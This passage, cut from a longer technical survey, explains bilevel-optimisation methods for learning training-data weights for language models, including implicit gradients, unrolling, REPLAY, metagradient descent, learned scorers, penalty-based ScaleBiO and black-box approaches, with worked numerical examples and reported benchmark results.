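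$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} \approx -\frac{\ell_i(\theta + \epsilon v) - \ell_i(\theta - \epsilon v)}{2\epsilon}.$$

Small moves along $v$ raise the target loss. If an example's loss also rises, it has something in common with the target set, and its weight goes up. For the two-example problem with plain gradient descent, this calculation gives exactly −1.2 because the Hessian is actually 1.

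Choe and colleagues tested SAMA on text classification with noisy, automatically generated labels, using BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model. On one news dataset, SAMA used 14.3 gigabytes of memory and processed 142 examples a second, compared with 26.0 gigabytes and 83 examples a second for the Neumann series. Conjugate gradients did slightly worse than the Neumann series. The optimiser correction added almost no memory use or running time but had a large effect on accuracy. On Yelp reviews, accuracy was 84.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 81.0% with reweighting but no correction, and 93.6% with both reweighting and the correction.

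These gains may not come entirely from the data weights. SAMA also moves the model slightly down the target gradient at each outer update, so the model learns directly from clean examples that the baseline did not have. The researchers lacked the computing resources to test models with more than a billion parameters.

### Unrolling the training steps

Unrolling treats the training run as one long calculation and differentiates the whole of it. The model does not need to reach a minimum, because the result is the derivative of the model that the run actually produces. With plain gradient descent, each training step is

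$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

The calculation begins at the last step $T$ with the target gradient, $a_T = \nabla L_{\text{target}}(\theta_T)$, and carries it backwards one step at a time:

$$a_t = (I - \eta H_t) \, a_{t+1},$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the weighted training loss at step $t$. The vector $a_t$ shows how a small change in the parameters at step $t$ would alter the final target loss. A data weight affects the model at every step, so its outer gradient is a sum over steps:

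$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} a_{t+1} \cdot \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

If the two-example problem starts at $t = 0$ with $w = 0.5$ and a step size of 0.5, the gradients from A and B cancel and the parameter stays at zero. The last step contributes −0.6 to the outer gradient, the one before it −0.3, the one before that −0.15, and so on. The running totals equal the Neumann estimates above. More generally, the first term of the Neumann series corresponds to unrolling one step, and *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* notes that replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity is equivalent to one-step unrolling.

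Working backwards through training requires its intermediate states, which take up a lot of memory. A forward version avoids this by updating the derivatives during training, but its computation grows with the number of data weights, so it is impractical for a hundred thousand examples. Some researchers have made training reversible, so that a program can reconstruct earlier states from later ones. Engstrom and colleagues point out that even plain gradient descent isn't reversible and that reconstruction loses numerical precision. Unrolling only a few steps takes the least computation, but it can bias the data weights.

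### The bias of short horizons

In the earlier runs of the two-example problem, which used a step size of 0.1, the best weight depended on the length of the inner training. The table gives the same calculation for a method that unrolls only a few steps, with a step size of 0.5 and again starting at $t = 0$.

| Steps unrolled | Weight on A that looks best | Target loss if training then continues to the end |
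|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| 3 | about 0.84 | 0.004 |
| No limit | 0.8 | 0 |

After one step, B looks useless because the problem it corrects, overshooting the target, has not yet occurred.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) named this effect in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, while studying step sizes. Large steps can speed up learning over a long run, but they also make the loss noisier in the short term. A method that evaluates the model too early therefore tends to select small steps. In their experiments, it selected step sizes too small by several orders of magnitude, even when it evaluated the model 100 steps ahead.

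A short look ahead does less harm if training continues between weight updates. Suppose that after every training step the developer adjusts $w$ slightly, based on one step of unrolling from the current $t$. In the two-example problem, $w$ still settles at 0.8, because once $t$ passes 0.6, one more step is enough to show that A has too much weight. Many practical methods work this way, differentiating through only the last few steps of a much longer run. But the counterexample from Das and colleagues shows that this can still fail when a misleading source helps more at first.

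### Replaying training instead of storing it

Engstrom and colleagues use an algorithm called REPLAY to compute exact outer gradients over a much longer horizon, thousands of training steps. Storing the result of every arithmetic operation would take terabytes even for a small classifier of handwritten digits. A method that needs less storage saves only the state at the end of each training step and recomputes the operations within a step when needed. With Adam, a state contains the parameters and two running averages for each parameter. For a two-billion-parameter model trained in full, each state takes about 24 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so 1,000 steps would need about 24 terabytes.

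REPLAY stores a small number of states and recreates the others by repeating parts of the training. For a run of 1,000 steps that it divides into tens, it works as follows:

1. Train the model and save the states at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
2. Return to step 900, repeat the last hundred steps, and save every tenth state.
3. Return to step 990, repeat the last ten steps, and save every state.
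4. Carry the target gradient backwards through those ten steps, then delete their states.
5. Return to step 980 and do the same for the ten steps before 990, and continue in this way to the start of training.

REPLAY saves states at three levels, with about ten at each, so it holds about 30 at a time. In general, dividing each stretch into $k$ parts requires about $k \log_k T$ saved states and $1 + \log_k T$ training runs, so the choice of $k$ trades storage against computation.

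| Parts per level, $k$ | States held | Storage at 24 GB each | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 20 | 0.5 TB | about 11 |
| 10 | about 30 | 0.7 TB | 4 |
| 32 | about 64 | 1.5 TB | about 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 24 TB | 2 |

Repeated training must reproduce the original run, so the program has to fix every source of randomness. Counting the runs also underestimates the computation, because carrying the gradient backwards through a training step means differentiating a calculation that already contains a gradient. This takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass. The implementation needs higher-precision arithmetic than usual and cannot use some of the software that speeds up ordinary training.

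### Making training smooth enough

An exact gradient is useful only if it predicts the effect of a real change to the data. Engstrom and colleagues found that for ordinary training recipes the outer gradient was often infinite or otherwise unhelpful. Training can amplify a tiny change in the data into a large and erratic change in the final model, in which case the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points.

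A training recipe is metasmooth if small changes to the data have steady effects. This can be measured with three training runs. The first uses the original data, the second makes a small change in some direction, and the third makes twice that change. Each parameter gets a value of 1 if it moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, and −1 if it moves in opposite directions. The score is the average of these values, weighted by the size of each parameter's net movement from the first run to the third, so it lies between −1 and 1. For example, suppose one parameter moves by 0.3 and then by 0.2, while another moves by 0.1 and then by −0.2. The net movements have sizes 0.5 and 0.1, so the score is $(0.5 - 0.1)/0.6$, or about 0.67.

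The developer can then try variations of the recipe and keep one that is smooth and still accurate. For a small image classifier, wider layers and smaller final outputs made training smoother and reduced accuracy only slightly. For instruction tuning, the important settings were the step size and a small constant inside a square root in Adam's formula. Without the constant, the derivative of the square root becomes very large for parameters whose gradients are close to zero. Too large a constant also made training less smooth, so the researchers used the smoothness score to choose the constant and the step size together.

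Data selected using a smooth training recipe might not suit an ordinary one. The best evidence on this comes from a data poisoning experiment in which Engstrom and colleagues used outer gradients to make a model worse. Altering 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images reduced a smooth model's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The same images reduced an ordinary model's accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%, so most of the effect carried over. The experiment also shows that the gradients can predict the results of real training runs, but it does not test whether data weights for a language model transfer.

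### Metagradient descent

Metagradient descent uses these gradients to choose how many copies of each example the training set should contain. Counts are whole numbers and have no derivative, so Engstrom and colleagues add a temporary weight for each candidate. They train on the current counts and, at one chosen step $s$, add the term

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i \, \ell_i(\theta)$$

to the loss. Every $z_i$ is zero, so the term leaves training unchanged, but the target loss still has a derivative with respect to each $z_i$. A negative derivative means that adding a little of example $i$ at that step would lower the final target loss. Even examples with a count of zero get a derivative, so the method can bring back data that it dropped earlier.

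The method then adds one copy of each example with a negative derivative and removes one copy of each example with a positive derivative. Using only the sign of the derivative keeps the counts as whole numbers and prevents a few extreme derivatives from dominating the update. In the instruction-tuning experiments, each update covered a random 20% of the examples.

Because each change has a fixed size, the target loss may not fall steadily. In the two-example problem, if we start with one copy of each example, train to convergence each time, and let both counts change at every update, the counts of A and B go from (1, 1) to (2, 0), (2, 1), (3, 0), (3, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 1). The target loss goes from 0.18 to 0.08, 0.036, 0.08, 0.005, 0.08 and 0. The method drops and restores B three times before reaching the best ratio. A developer should therefore compare the data sets from several updates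 rather than simply keep the last one.

In the instruction-tuning experiments, the step $s$ was 150 steps before the end of training. The temporary weights affect only what happens after that step, so their derivative depends on only the last 150 steps. The method estimates the effect of adding a whole copy of an example, which would influence training whenever it appeared in a batch, from the effect of adding the example only at step $s$. The gradient is therefore exact for a slightly different change from the one the method makes, but it still accounts for many more training steps than one or two.

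The method did better than training on the full pool when used for LoRA fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model. It was also used to select image-text pairs in DataComp, a competition in which everyone trains the same model on data of their choice. Its lead over the previous best entry was about as large as that entry's lead over using unfiltered data. However, each update needs a new training run, and the runs must happen one after another, whereas a grid search over a few settings can run on many machines at once.

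### Scoring networks learned on small models

If a network produces the data weights, the chain rule converts the outer gradient with respect to those weights into a gradient with respect to the network's parameters. The developer can train this network using small models, for which second derivatives are feasible to compute, and then use it to choose data for a larger model. DataRater, BLISS and the Data Weighting Model all do this, but they compute the outer gradient differently.

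For DataRater, Calian and colleagues unroll two training steps at a time in each of eight inner models. They average the resulting updates to the scorer and restart the inner models from time to time, so that the scorer learns from models at different stages of training. The size of the inner models mattered more than most other settings, and 400 million parameters gave better results than 150 million. Software that reorganises the derivative calculation to save memory made the larger size feasible.

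The benefit depended heavily on how clean the data already was. The researchers trained a separate scorer for each of three text collections and chose how much to discard by testing a 50-million-parameter model. It was best to discard 75% of the Pile, which had the least prior filtering, 50% of a lightly filtered version of the web collection C4, and 10% of the fully filtered version. On the Pile, filtering raised a billion-parameter model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, from 41.5% to 46.2%. On fully filtered C4, accuracy rose only from 50.3% to 50.8%. Across all collections, model sizes and measures, filtering improved 73 of 84 results.

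In the best case, filtering reduced the computation needed to match ordinary training of a billion-parameter model by 46.6%, including the computation used to score the data. This excludes training the scorer, which took about 58% as much computation as one such run. Even with the largest saving, a developer would therefore need to train two models of that size, or one considerably larger model, to save computation overall.

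The lowest-scoring texts included scanning errors, broken character encodings and long lists of numbers, but also non-English text. The Pile is more than 97% English and the target set came from the same collection, so non-English text did little to lower the target loss. A low score therefore means that a text contributes little to this target, though the text may still be good.

*BLISS* uses the implicit gradient. Its inner model is a 160-million-parameter proxy for the one-billion-parameter language model that the developer wants to train. The inner loss penalises differences between the two models' predictions, so that both benefit from similar data. The scorer is about the same size as the proxy. In each round of selection after the first, the larger model trains on the top-scoring 20% of a new portion of C4.

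BLISS takes three gradient steps with a step size of 0.01 to find the vector $z$. If $z$ starts at zero each time, the result is the first three terms of a Neumann series, which correct little for curvature. In any direction with curvature between 0 and 10, this result is within 10% of 0.03 times the target gradient. BLISS may therefore behave much like a method that replaces the inverse Hessian with the identity.

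For the billion-parameter model, solving the two-level problem to learn the scorer took 1.3% of the total computation, and applying the scorer to all the candidate text took another 7.8%. The main comparison is with MATES, which tests the effect of individual examples by taking one training step on the full-sized model, then trains a small network to predict those effects. Selecting data took 11.8 hours with BLISS and 30.3 with MATES, but BLISS used more peak memory (74.5 gigabytes against 63.5).

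With BLISS, the billion-parameter model reached the final accuracy of MATES 1.7 times as fast. After the full training run, average accuracy on nine tasks was 47.9% for BLISS, 47.5% for MATES and 46.4% for random data. If the errors reported for the individual tasks are independent, each average has an uncertainty of about 0.45 points. The final lead over MATES is therefore inconclusive, while the lead over random data is more convincing. A 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 49.0% with the data BLISS had selected in the smaller experiment, compared with 47.6% for MATES.

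The Data Weighting Model, from *LLM Data Selection and Utilization via Dynamic Bi-level Optimization* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2025), changes how much each example in a batch counts without discarding any. It is a 370-million-parameter network that reads eight examples together, so an example's weight can depend on the other seven. The inner model is a language model of the same size, and the outer gradient comes from unrolling one training step. Training has five stages, and all examples count equally in the first. The researchers update the weighting network before each later stage, then hold it fixed while the language model trains.

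With 30 billion tokens of randomly chosen text, learned weights raised average accuracy on nine tasks from 44.0% to 45.0% when prompts contained no worked examples, and from 45.1% to 46.4% when they contained two. Nearly four-fifths of the gain without examples came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and the other eight tasks improved by only about 0.2 points on average. *BLISS* also reports that BoolQ strongly affected its averages, so a small change in a nine-task average is weak evidence that the data is better in general.

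Yu and colleagues then used the trained weighting network on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which added about 9% to the training compute. When the model was trained on random data, the weights raised its accuracy with two worked examples from 47.6% to 48.7%. They made no difference on data that another method had chosen for its resemblance to books and Wikipedia. Training on twice as much random text without weights raised accuracy more, to 51.4%.

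The weighting network also changed during training, later giving more weight to text that required expertise and less to text that was merely well written. A model trained with the final version of the network from the start improved faster at first but finished behind one trained with the network as it changed. This suggests that a fixed ranking of examples can lose some of the benefit, at least over a long training run.

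Researchers have tested all three scoring networks mainly on pre-training, so their results may not carry over to fine-tuning. A fine-tuning pool is usually smaller and cleaner than a collection of web text, and DataRater's small gains on filtered C4 suggest that a scorer may have less to remove from it. Calian and colleagues briefly tried fine-tuning, using LoRA on inner models with 27 billion parameters and a target set of human-selected conversations. The scorer gave much more weight to forum posts, podcasts and other conversational text, as intended, but the team reports no scores for a model trained on the selected data.

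## Solving it without second derivatives

The penalty method needs only ordinary gradients, so a developer can use it to learn data weights directly on a large model instead of training a scorer on small ones. The developer trains two copies of the model, one of them also on the target set, and adjusts each data weight according to the difference between the copies' losses.

### Replacing the inner problem with a penalty

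Let $G(w, \theta) = \sum_i w_i \, \ell_i(\theta)$ be the weighted training loss. The inner problem requires $\theta$ to bring this loss to its minimum, which is the same as requiring that the gap

$$G(w, \theta) - \min_u G(w, u)$$

be zero. The gap cannot be negative, since no model has a loss below the minimum. The penalty method allows a positive gap but charges for it at a rate $g$:

$$\min_{w,\, \theta} \; L_{\text{target}}(\theta) + g \, \Big[ G(w, \theta) - \min_u G(w, u) \Big].$$

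The larger $g$ is, the closer this comes to the original two-level problem. The method estimates the minimum inside the brackets by training a second copy of the model, $u$, on the weighted data alone. The first copy, $\theta$, trains on the weighted data and the target set together.

Researchers have used penalties to solve two-level problems since at least the early 1990s. In *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, Kwon, Kwon and colleagues (2023) bounded the number of steps that a method using only first derivatives needs when its gradients are noisy, as they are when each is computed from a small batch of data. They believe theirs is the first such bound.

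In the two-example problem, the gap is $\tfrac{1}{2}\big(t - (2w-1)\big)^2$. For a fixed weight $w$ on example A, the second copy settles at $2w-1$ and the first at

$$t = \frac{0.6 + g(2w-1)}{1+g},$$

which lies between the target's optimum and the training optimum. At equal weights the second copy is at 0, while the first is at 0.3 for $g = 1$ and at about 0.055 for $g = 10$.

### Why two losses are enough

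Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, shows that the derivative of the penalised objective with respect to a data weight depends only on the weight's direct effect. Changing the weight also changes both trained copies, but each copy is at a minimum, where the loss is flat, so a small movement of the model has no first-order effect on the loss.

We can check this on the two-example problem. The lowest weighted training loss is $2w(1-w)$, which has slope $2-4w$. If we hold the second copy fixed at $u = 2w-1$ and change only the weights, the slope is $\ell_A(u) - \ell_B(u) = -2u$, which is also $2-4w$.

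The theorem applies to both copies, and the target loss does not contain the data weights directly. The derivative with respect to $w_i$ is therefore

$$g \, \big[ \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(u) \big].$$

If training on the target set has lowered the loss on example $i$, the example has something in common with the target set and its weight goes up. If training has raised the loss, the weight goes down. Computing the change in loss takes two loss evaluations per example and no derivatives of the training process.

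At $w = 0.5$ in the two-example problem, the resulting gradient is $-1.2g/(1+g)$:

| Penalty $g$ | First copy | Second copy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0 | −1.09 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 0 | −1.19 |
| Exact outer gradient | | | −1.2 |

The result approaches the implicit gradient because training has the same effect as multiplying by the inverse Hessian. For large $g$, the target set moves the first copy away from the second by about $-\tfrac{1}{g} H^{-1} \nabla L_{\text{target}}$. The move is largest where the training loss is flattest, since moving in those directions adds little to the penalty. Multiplying this move by $g \nabla \ell_i$ gives the implicit gradient. In the earlier two-parameter case, with curvatures of 10 and 1, the one-step rule wrongly gave a training example more weight. With the penalty method, the first copy moves by $-0.1/g$ in the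 first direction and $1/g$ in the second. This raises the example's loss by $0.7/g$, so the method correctly reduces its weight.

### How large the penalty should be

A small $g$ makes the gradient inaccurate, and Kwon and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the error shrinks at least as fast as $1/g$. An inaccurate gradient can still lead to the right final weights. In the two-example problem, the penalised objective is $g/(1+g)$ times the true outer loss, so its lowest point is at $w = 0.8$ for any $g$. This happens because one weighting gives the best possible target loss with no gap. The choice of $g$ affects the final weights when the objective contains competing terms. With the earlier entropy term at strength 0.47, the best weight on A is 0.70. The penalty method gives 0.69 for $g = 10$ and 0.65 for $g = 1$, because a small $g$ understates the target loss relative to the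 entropy term.

A large $g$, however, magnifies small training errors. If the second copy is 0.01 away from its minimum, the gradient in the two-example problem is wrong by $0.02g$. That is 0.2 for $g = 10$, but 2 for $g = 100$, which is larger than the gradient itself. At equal weights, the worst-case total of the two errors is lowest when $g$ is about 7. A large $g$ also requires smaller training steps. The first copy's loss has curvature $1+g$, so plain gradient descent diverges if the step size exceeds 0.18 for $g = 10$ or 0.02 for $g = 100$.

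Kwon and colleagues therefore start with a small penalty and raise it as the copies approach their optima. By their analysis, $g$ should grow in inverse proportion to the square root of the copies' distance from their optima. They add that a developer who can accept a slightly biased answer can reach one sooner by keeping $g$ constant and taking larger steps.

### Dropping the second copy

A second copy takes memory and roughly doubles the computation. Under interpolation the method does not need it, because a model that fits every example has zero training loss for any weights. The objective becomes

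$$\min_{w,\, \theta} \; L_{\text{target}}(\theta) + g \sum_i w_i \, \ell_i(\theta).$$

Shen and colleagues use this shortcut in SEAL. The derivative for the $i$th example reduces to $g \, \ell_i(\theta)$, so the weight moves towards examples on which the first copy has a low loss.

The two-example problem violates the assumption, because no value of $t$ fits both A and B. Without the second copy, the objective contains an extra term, $2g\,w(1-w)$, which is largest at equal weights and zero when all the weight is on one example. At $w = 0.5$ the gradient is the same as before, so the method starts in the right direction, but the weight passes 0.8 and continues to 1. The target loss of the first copy is then 0.02 for $g = 1$ and 0.066 for $g = 10$, approaching 0.08 as $g$ grows. A new model trained on A alone, the selected data, has a loss of exactly 0.08.

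The result also depends on the initial weight on A. With $g = 10$ and the first copy fully trained at each update, a weight that starts below 0.47 falls to 0 instead. The method then selects only B, the worst choice available, and the target loss after retraining is 1.28.

Similar conflicts arise in language data. If a pool contains two different responses to the same prompt with equal weights, a model of any size can do no better than give each a probability of one half, which makes its average loss over the two 0.69. Putting all the weight on one response lowers the minimum loss to zero, so the shortcut favours doing so even when the target set supports both.

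The shortcut also favours easy examples, whether or not they are useful. Suppose training on the target set lowers one example's loss from 2.0 to 1.9 and raises another's from 0.3 to 0.4. The two-copy method correctly gives the first example more weight and the second less. The one-copy shortcut compares only the final losses, 1.9 and 0.4, and favours the second example. The shortcut is safest when the model can fit the whole pool closely and the examples are about equally predictable.

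### ScaleBiO step by step

ScaleBiO applies the two-copy method to whole data sources. The version of the paper that Pan and colleagues published in 2025 gives each source $k$ an adjustable number $\omega_k$, and a softmax turns these numbers into shares $p_k$. Each step of the algorithm does the following:

1. Choose one block of parameters at random in each copy of the model.
2. Draw a batch of training data and a batch of target data.
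3. In the chosen block of the second copy, $u$, take a gradient step that lowers the weighted training loss.
4. In the chosen block of the first copy, $\theta$, take a gradient step that lowers the target loss plus $g$ times the weighted training loss.
5. Compare the two copies' losses on the training batch and update the numbers $\omega_k$.

For the last step, let $d_k$ be the first copy's average loss on source $k$ minus the second copy's. The chain rule for the softmax gives the derivative

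$$g \, p_k \Big( d_k - \sum_j p_j d_j \Big).$$

A source gains weight if $d_k$ is below its weighted average over all sources. Both copies use the same training batch in this comparison, so an unusually hard batch raises both losses, and much of the noise cancels before the algorithm multiplies the difference by $g$.

ScaleBiO changes the weights before either copy has finished training. In the two-example problem, suppose both copies start at 0 with equal weights, $g = 10$ and a step size of 0.05. The first gradient for the weights is zero because the copies are identical. If we hold the weights fixed, the gradient estimate is −0.6 at the second step and −0.87 at the third, and it approaches −1.09. The weights therefore have to change slowly enough for the copies to adjust.

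Training in blocks saves memory. At two bytes per number, the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model take 64 gigabytes. Ordinary training with Adam also stores a gradient and two running averages for every parameter, which brings the total to 256 gigabytes, or 512 for two copies of the model. With block updates, the two sets of parameters take 128 gigabytes, and the program stores gradients and averages only for the blocks being trained. Pan and colleagues say the memory required is of the same order as for full fine-tuning of one model.

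The published version's comparison with other methods lists Qwen-2.5-32B as ScaleBiO's largest model, and the experiments ran on eight H100 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An appendix also gives learned data weights for the slightly larger Yi-34B, which the 2024 preprint by Pan and colleagues reported running on eight A40s. The researchers also fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but they used data weights learned on an eight-billion-parameter model. The published experiments took about 6,000 processor-hours in total, or roughly a month on eight processors.

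Learning the weights is separate from training the final model. In the large experiments, Pan and colleagues drew 3,000 examples from each source and made three passes through them with $g = 100$. They then drew a new training set according to the learned shares and fine-tuned the final model on it. The final model therefore does not depend on either copy, but this approach requires another training run. They also tried eight step sizes for the two copies and chose among these sizes using another set of held-out examples.

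### Checks with known answers

The checks on GPT-2 used $g = 10$ and three passes through the data. In the denoising check, where nine in ten responses were only a full stop, the clean source's share of the weight rose from half to nearly all in about 400 steps. A simple rule about response length would also detect such an obvious fault.

The language check is harder because the answer lies between the extremes. Over about 3,000 steps, the shares of Chinese and English move from equal to nearly 6:4, the mix in the target set. At exactly 6:4, the weighted training data and the target set have the same composition, so both copies are trained towards the same model. Their losses then differ only by chance, so nothing pushes the weights consistently in either direction. The check shows that ScaleBiO can match the target set's mixture. It is less clear that 6:4 gives a much better model than,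 say, 5:5, since a model that can learn the two languages separately might do about as well with either.

A third check varies the quality of the responses. Two sources share the same kinds of instructions, but GPT-4 wrote the responses in one and a weaker model wrote those in the other. The GPT-4 source supplies 1,000 of the 10,000 training examples and all 1,000 target examples, and ScaleBiO moves most of the weight to it. The target set defines which source counts as better, so the weight would presumably have moved to the other source if the weaker model had written the target responses.

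### What the convergence results guarantee

The guarantees concern reaching a point where the outer gradient is small, which may not be the best weighting because the outer loss may have several low points or flat stretches. Kwon and colleagues prove that with noise at both levels, the average squared gradient falls roughly as $K^{-2/7}$ after $K$ steps, so halving the gradient takes about 128 times as many steps. Pan and colleagues prove the same rate for ScaleBiO with block updates. Kwon and colleagues write the rate as $\epsilon^{-7/2}$ because their $\epsilon$ bounds the squared gradient, while Pan and colleagues write it as $\epsilon^{-7}$ because theirs bounds the gradient itself.

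*Near-Optimal Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles* (2023) later improved the rate by reducing the exponent from 7 to 6. Pan and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles*, prove that no method using only noisy gradients can improve on 6 under the standard smoothness assumptions. They also show that the best exponent falls towards 4 as more of the training loss's derivatives are smooth.

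| Information and assumptions | Steps needed for gradient size $\epsilon$ | Factor for halving the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients only, Kwon and colleagues and ScaleBiO | $\epsilon^{-7}$ | 128 |
| Gradients only, best possible under standard smoothness | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | 64 |
| Gradients only, one further order of smoothness | $\epsilon^{-5}$ | 32 |
| Second derivatives available | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | 16 |

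Pan and Yang reach the optimal rate without a penalty. Their algorithm keeps a running estimate of the vector $z$ from the implicit gradient and replaces each Hessian-vector product with a difference between training gradients at nearby points. Closer points give a more accurate derivative, but dividing by a smaller distance magnifies the noise in the gradients. Averaging larger batches reduces that noise.

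These rates describe the worst case, so a method with a slower guarantee may not be slower in practice. Kwon and colleagues learned weights for 19,000 handwritten digits, some of them mislabelled, using 1,000 correctly labelled ones as the target set. Their method did at least as well as one that uses second derivatives, and sometimes better with small batches. They suggest that small batches make Hessian estimates much noisier than gradient estimates.

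The more serious limitation is that all these results assume a strongly convex inner problem, in which the training loss curves upwards by at least some amount $\mu$ in every direction. Language models do not satisfy this. With LoRA, for example, doubling one thin matrix and halving the other leaves their product unchanged, and therefore the loss too, so there is a direction with no curvature. Kwon and colleagues' proof requires $g$ to exceed a constant divided by $\mu$, and their bound on the bias grows as $1/\mu^3$. The required $g$ and the bound both become infinite as $\mu$ approaches zero.

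If this assumption fails, it can affect the weights as well as the proof. With several minima, the two copies may settle in different ones for reasons unrelated to the target set. If this makes an example's loss differ by 0.02 between the copies, a penalty of 100 turns the difference into an error of 2 in the gradient. The second copy may even end with a higher training loss than the first, so that the estimated gap is negative and the penalty lowers the first copy's objective instead of raising it.

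Theory is also of little help in choosing $g$ for a real run. The ScaleBiO theorem sets $g = K^{1/7}$, which reaches 10 only after ten million steps. Pan and colleagues used 10 for runs of a few hundred to a few thousand steps. They describe the learned weights as optimal, but for a language model, evidence for that has to come from experiments.

### Weights for whole conversations

BOOST, the method in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, uses the same two-copy objective, with a scoring network that weights each conversation separately. Each round trains the second copy on the weighted data, resets the first copy to the second's parameters, trains the first with the target data added, and then updates the scorer. The reset is the main change, and it means that the two copies' losses differ mainly because of the target data. The scorer learns up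 to ten times more slowly than the models so that it doesn't respond to copies that haven't settled.

The experiments use offline reinforcement learning rather than plain supervised fine-tuning. The model learns from recorded conversations to predict how much reward will follow a reply, then favours replies with high predicted reward. The tasks are Twenty Questions, negotiating a car sale and shopping on a simulated website. The researchers tried two training losses, Monte Carlo, which fits observed rewards directly, and ILQL. The table gives average rewards with limited real data and added machine-generated conversations. The model is GPT-2 for the first two tasks and Llama-3-8B for shopping.

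| Task and training loss | Equal weights | One weight per source | One weight per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, Monte Carlo | 1.01 | 2.80 | 3.46 |
| Twenty Questions, ILQL | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Car sale, Monte Carlo | 31.08 | 41.58 | 40.92 |
| Car sale, ILQL | 25.94 | 29.06 | 34.91 |
| Shopping, Monte Carlo | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Shopping, ILQL | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The middle column shows ScaleBiO's approach, with one weight for real conversations and one for generated ones. Individual weights do better in five of the six cases, but the two source weights provide more than half the improvement in most of them. Each result comes from 64 test conversations. If the source-weight results are about as uncertain as those for BOOST, individual weights lead by more than two standard errors only in Twenty Questions with the Monte Carlo loss.

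Some of the gain over equal weights may come from something other than the weighting. The first copy trains directly on the target conversations, whose topics match those of the test, while the loss in ordinary training does not include them. Comparing source weights with conversation weights is fairer in this respect, because both methods use the same target data in the same way. With ten times as much training data, the generated conversations helped less, and weighting the real conversations alone beat BOOST in three of the six cases.

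### Treating fine-tuning as a black box

The penalty method still needs the gradient of the training loss, which a developer may not have if an outside service does the fine-tuning. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) presents a method, LeGo-BiO, that uses only the trained models the service returns. It changes one data weight, obtains a newly trained model and divides the change in the parameters by the change in the weight. The dot product of this ratio with the gradient of the target loss gives the outer gradient for that weight.

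In the two-example problem, suppose the weight on A rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the trained parameter goes from 0 to 0.2. The ratio of the parameter's change to the weight's change is 2. The target loss has slope −0.4 at the new model, so the estimated outer gradient is 2 × −0.4 = −0.8. This estimate is exact because the trained parameter depends linearly on the weight.

The number of training runs limits the method to a few weights. Updating $d$ weights once takes $d+1$ trained models, or 19 for a collection of 18 sources and 100,001 for a pool of 100,000 examples. Qiu and colleagues recommend the method for problems with a moderate number of outer variables and suggest updating a few randomly chosen variables at a time in larger problems. The penalty method trains two copies of the model however many weights there are.

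The convergence proof assumes, in place of strong convexity, that the inner problem has one solution and that a model's distance from it is at most a constant times the size of the training gradient. Some non-convex problems satisfy this, but a large model with many equally good solutions does not. The proposed extension to several solutions adds conditions on how the training process chooses among them. Random variation between training runs can also distort the results. In the two-example problem, if each trained parameter could be off by 0.01 and the weight changes by 0.01, the ratio of 2 could be wrong by as much as 2. The developer would need to fix the starting model and the order of the data, or make larger changes to the weights.

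Qiu and colleagues tested LeGo-BiO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of response pairs in which people marked the one they preferred. The method learns one weight for all the chosen responses and another for all the rejected ones, and the target set contains only chosen responses. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA of rank 8 and compared LeGo-BiO with three methods that use second derivatives. LeGo-BiO reached a similar loss to all three and converged faster than two of them, which the researchers attribute to more accurate inner solutions. The test is about as easy as the earlier HelpSteer one, because it has only two weights and an obvious right answer. The loss curves show that the optimisation works but do not measure how much the weights improve the model's responses.

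### Learning from sampled subsets

Zhou and colleagues' method, which trains on sampled subsets to learn a probability of keeping each example, also treats training as a black box. It makes the choices behind low target losses more likely. If $p(m \mid s)$ is the probability of drawing the subset $m$ given the keeping probabilities $s$, then

$$\nabla_s \, \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{target}}(m)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{target}}(m) \, \nabla_s \log p(m \mid s)\big].$$

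The right-hand side contains the derivative of the sampling rule, which is a simple formula, but not that of the training process. In reinforcement learning, this estimator is called the policy gradient.

The estimate is correct on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a method trains on A alone with probability $s = 0.5$ and on B alone otherwise, giving a target loss of 0.08 for A or 1.28 for B. The estimated derivative is $0.08/0.5 = 0.16$ when the sample is A and $-1.28/0.5 = -2.56$ when it is B. These average to the correct value, −1.2, but drawing A makes A less likely next time even though it is the better choice. Subtracting the average loss, 0.68, before multiplying fixes this, since both samples then give −1.2. In a pool of thousands, some noise always remains, because a single loss is used to judge every example in the subset.

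Each sample also requires a training run. In *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection*, Wan, Zhang and Jin (2025) estimate that Zhou and colleagues' approach takes 50 to 100 times as much computation as training once on the full data. Wan, Zhang and Jin's method, CADS, combines subset sampling with a penalty. It also fixes the total number of examples used in training, counting repeats, so a smaller subset gets more passes.

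CADS replaces the second copy of the model with a single number. Before selecting data, the researchers measure the training loss that the budget allows at several subset sizes and fit a curve $l$ to the results. The penalty is then

$$g \, \big( G(m, \theta) - l(|m|) \big)^2,$$

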